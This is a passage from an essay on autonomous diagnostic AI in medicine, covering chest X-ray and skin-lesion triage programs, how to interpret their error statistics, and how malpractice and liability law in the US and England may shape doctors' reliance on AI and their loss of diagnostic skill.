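Chest X-rays are different, because radiologists do have the skill. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports films it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested such a program in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), using films of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals and thoracic radiologists' readings as the reference standard. The program flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%), and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original radiology reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal films, though radiologists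 may leave out findings that don't matter for the patient.

Because of this caution, the program cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films. It also cleared the 10 abnormal films it had missed, so one in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal, although only one of the 10 had a critical finding. The study used stored images, so it only estimates what would happen in practice.

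The British National Health Service has gone further with skin cancer. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions that a family doctor has referred urgently. It can clear harmless lesions, so a dermatologist sees only the others. In 2025 NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service in England, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

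People often describe this kind of triage by the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, which can make a program sound better than it is. Suppose 1,000 referred lesions include 60 cancers, and a program clears 500 lesions, two of which are cancers. Then 99.6% of the cleared lesions are harmless, but about 94% would be harmless if the 500 had been chosen at random. The share of cancers missed is more informative. The program misses two of the 60, while random selection would miss about 30. Catching a missed cancer then depends on the patient coming back if the lesion changes.

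"Reliable enough" thus meant finding 87% of cases of an eye disease that clinics check for again every year. The same figure would be alarming for a chest X-ray that nobody will look at again. In all three examples, the program's job is narrow and specialists still see the patients it doesn't clear, so the programs are to some extent safe when they fail.

Europe's AI Act doesn't obviously forbid such systems. Article 14 ties the required oversight to a system's autonomy, so a hospital could presumably comply by auditing a sample of the cleared films and stopping the program if too many turned out to be abnormal. The auditors would need to read films well, but the other radiologists wouldn't need to keep practicing on normal films for this purpose.

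### Why malpractice law may discourage disagreement

Where a doctor remains in charge, malpractice law affects how she uses the AI's advice. An American court generally asks whether she met the standard of care, meaning the skill and judgement of a reasonably competent doctor in her position. Froomkin and colleagues argue that once an AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, this standard will eventually require doctors to use it. The pressure to use AI would build more slowly in states where doctors can still defend themselves by showing that they followed customary practice, but it would increase once most of the specialty used AI.

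A doctor who follows the AI would then be fairly safe even when it is wrong, because she did what the standard required. If she overrides it and is wrong, she takes what the article calls "a terrible malpractice risk". The article compares this to aviation, where a court may infer negligence from a pilot's decision to switch from autopilot to manual control in a crisis.

This could harm patients even if the doctor knows when she is likely to be right. Suppose she disagrees with the AI about 100 patients, and she is right about 60 of them and the AI about 40. If she overrides it, 40 patients get a wrong diagnosis, and each has a strong claim against her. If she defers, 60 get a wrong diagnosis, but she can answer every claim by pointing to the AI's record. Deferring is therefore safer for her but worse for her patients overall. She also has little reason to keep up a skill that she can use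 only at her own risk.

Froomkin and colleagues allow one exception, for a diagnosis so absurd that any reasonable doctor should have noticed the error. Relying on it would be negligent, possibly grossly so, and they conclude that doctors will still need comprehensive training. The exception seems too narrow to support that conclusion, because noticing that an AI has diagnosed a pregnancy complication in a man takes far less skill than noticing a faint tumour that it missed.

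Froomkin and colleagues consider several ways to change the law. Legislators could declare that failing to use AI is never malpractice, but that would deprive patients of a better diagnosis. A narrower rule would still require doctors to consult the AI, but would protect them from liability for overriding it unless they were grossly negligent. They think this rule is better, but expect that doctors would then override the AI too freely and harm patients whose AI diagnosis was correct.

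They favor making meaningful review by a doctor part of the standard of care. A patient couldn't win merely by showing that the doctor departed from the AI's answer, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was appropriate on the facts. They admit that "meaningful" is vague, that courts would have to work out the details case by case, and that some patients may be unable to afford care that includes a review.

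Another problem with the proposal is that a doctor's review can make an accurate AI's diagnoses worse, as the earlier section on overriding showed. Froomkin and colleagues want the review largely to keep human diagnoses in the data from which later systems learn. Their rule might therefore give a patient today a slightly less accurate diagnosis for the benefit of patients in twenty years. That may be justified, but a standard of care normally exists to protect the patient being treated. The rule would also fail in its purpose if the reviewers had lost their skill, since they would add few correct diagnoses that the AI hadn't already made.

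### Does a better average create a duty?

Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues about the legal implications of an AI's record. She argues that under English law a doctor isn't negligent merely for declining to follow a statistically superior machine. Her article covers programs that analyse medical data, but not generative AI.

English courts use a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a duty to use an AI arises only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits to judge when it is suitable. A doctor who then declined to use it would need a good reason, such as a patient unlike those it was designed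 for, and not just general unease.

Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular result only if she can understand in clinical terms why the AI produced it. The software might show that a lesion's size and growth account for most of a cancer warning, and that the patient is older than nearly everyone in the training data. The doctor can then check whether the explanation fits what she knows about the patient.

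One of Berz's reasons is that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. This is a good argument for a leading specialist, but it weakens as doctors lose skill, because the AI is most likely to outperform a deskilled doctor. Her other main reason holds up better. An AI may improve the average while doing worse for people with rare conditions or from minorities who are poorly represented in its training data, and she doesn't think the law should sacrifice them to improve the overall result. But doctors can protect these patients only if they can recognise when the AI is wrong, or at least know which patients it hasn't been tested on.

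Requiring an explanation can also harm patients. Suppose hospitals have shown over many years that an AI finds more cancers than any of their doctors, but it can't provide an explanation for its findings. Under Berz's approach, a doctor could disregard it without being negligent, even if she then missed cancers it had found. London's argument about aspirin, described earlier, counts against Berz's approach, because doctors already use treatments that work for reasons they don't understand.

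Berz doesn't fully protect doctors who follow the AI either. Following an endorsed system would normally be reasonable, but a doctor could be negligent if she used it outside its intended purpose or ignored an examination that contradicted it. If the condition is grave and the AI gives no discernible reason for its output, she may have a duty to investigate further. Meeting these requirements takes some clinical skill, though often less than making the diagnosis from scratch.

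### "It's still 100% on me"

Doctors seem to expect courts to blame them whatever the AI does. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians, from first-year residents to experienced specialists. They showed the physicians a mock-up of an AI that recommends drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it. The title comes from a physician who said that, as the prescriber, they would still be entirely responsible. Another said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

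The physicians worried as much about legal uncertainty as about responsibility. They knew that clicking through a safety warning in an electronic record creates evidence that they read it. They didn't know whether opening an AI's explanation would count as similar evidence, or whether a lawyer could use their feedback to the software against them. One physician would email the medical director about an error rather than use the tool's feedback button, for fear of becoming responsible for every error left unreported. Such caution would keep developers from getting corrections from the people best placed to make them.

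Many of the physicians planned to protect themselves in ways that depend on skill. All but one would make an initial decision and check it against guidelines before seeing the AI's recommendation. Almost all would consult a trusted colleague about a difficult case and write down what they agreed. Consulting a colleague works as long as the colleague can add something to the AI's output. If the colleague has also stopped working without AI, the note may protect the doctor in court without protecting the patient.

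The study shows what some physicians believe, not how a court would rule. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and the tool was hypothetical and chose drugs instead of making diagnoses. But the physicians said that legal ambiguity would lead them to avoid the tool. Fear of liability could therefore preserve some skill for a while by keeping doctors away from AI, but patients whom AI would have helped would miss out.

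### Liability for a skill the doctor has lost

Courts generally don't accept a doctor's poor ability as an excuse. As Berz explains, English law measures her against a reasonably competent doctor, so that patients can rely on a common standard without investigating who is treating them. This is fair to a patient, who has no way of knowing that his radiologist has stopped reading scans without AI. It can also be fair to a doctor who signs that she has done a check she knows she can't do, because she has misled everyone who relies on her signature.

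Holding a radiologist responsible is less fair if she doesn't know her skill has faded, and experts may not notice this, as an earlier section explained. She may not control her working conditions either. If her hospital gives her 400 AI reports to approve in an eight-hour day, she has just over a minute for each. Suppose she misses a tumour that was visible on one of the films. A court that considers only what a competent radiologist would have seen may find her negligent, although the hospital created most of the risk.

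The usual negligence test works oddly if a whole profession loses a skill, because it judges doctors against their peers. One deskilled radiologist among skilled colleagues falls below the standard, but if all of them are deskilled, a responsible body of opinion may accept that nobody can find certain tumours without AI, and the standard falls. A court could still use *Bolitho* to decide that it was illogical to let the skill disappear, but that would be a criticism of hospitals and medical schools more than of the doctor being sued.

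It would make more sense to place liability with whoever could have prevented the loss. Article 26 is consistent with this, since it makes the hospital responsible for choosing competent overseers. A hospital can measure its doctors' unaided performance, pay for practice and limit how many reports they approve, while an individual doctor can do little of this. A hospital that does none of these things should bear the cost when a review it advertised as a safeguard proves worthless. Berz adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it should have kept, so a hospital couldn't easily escape liability by not recording how its doctors used the AI.

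When nobody reviews the case, the developer is the more natural defendant. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' misdiagnoses. Froomkin and colleagues note that product-liability claims would give suppliers a reason to take care, though patients might struggle to prove a program defective from a single error. Berz mentions schemes that compensate patients for harm that can't be traced to anyone's fault, without requiring them to prove negligence.

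Moving all liability to hospitals and developers would give doctors less reason to pay attention. A doctor should remain responsible for the checks she can still be expected to make, such as confirming that the scan belongs to the right patient, that the AI is approved for this use, and that its answer doesn't contradict what the patient has told her. If a hospital also wants her to find tumours the AI misses, it should test whether she can before asking her to sign off.
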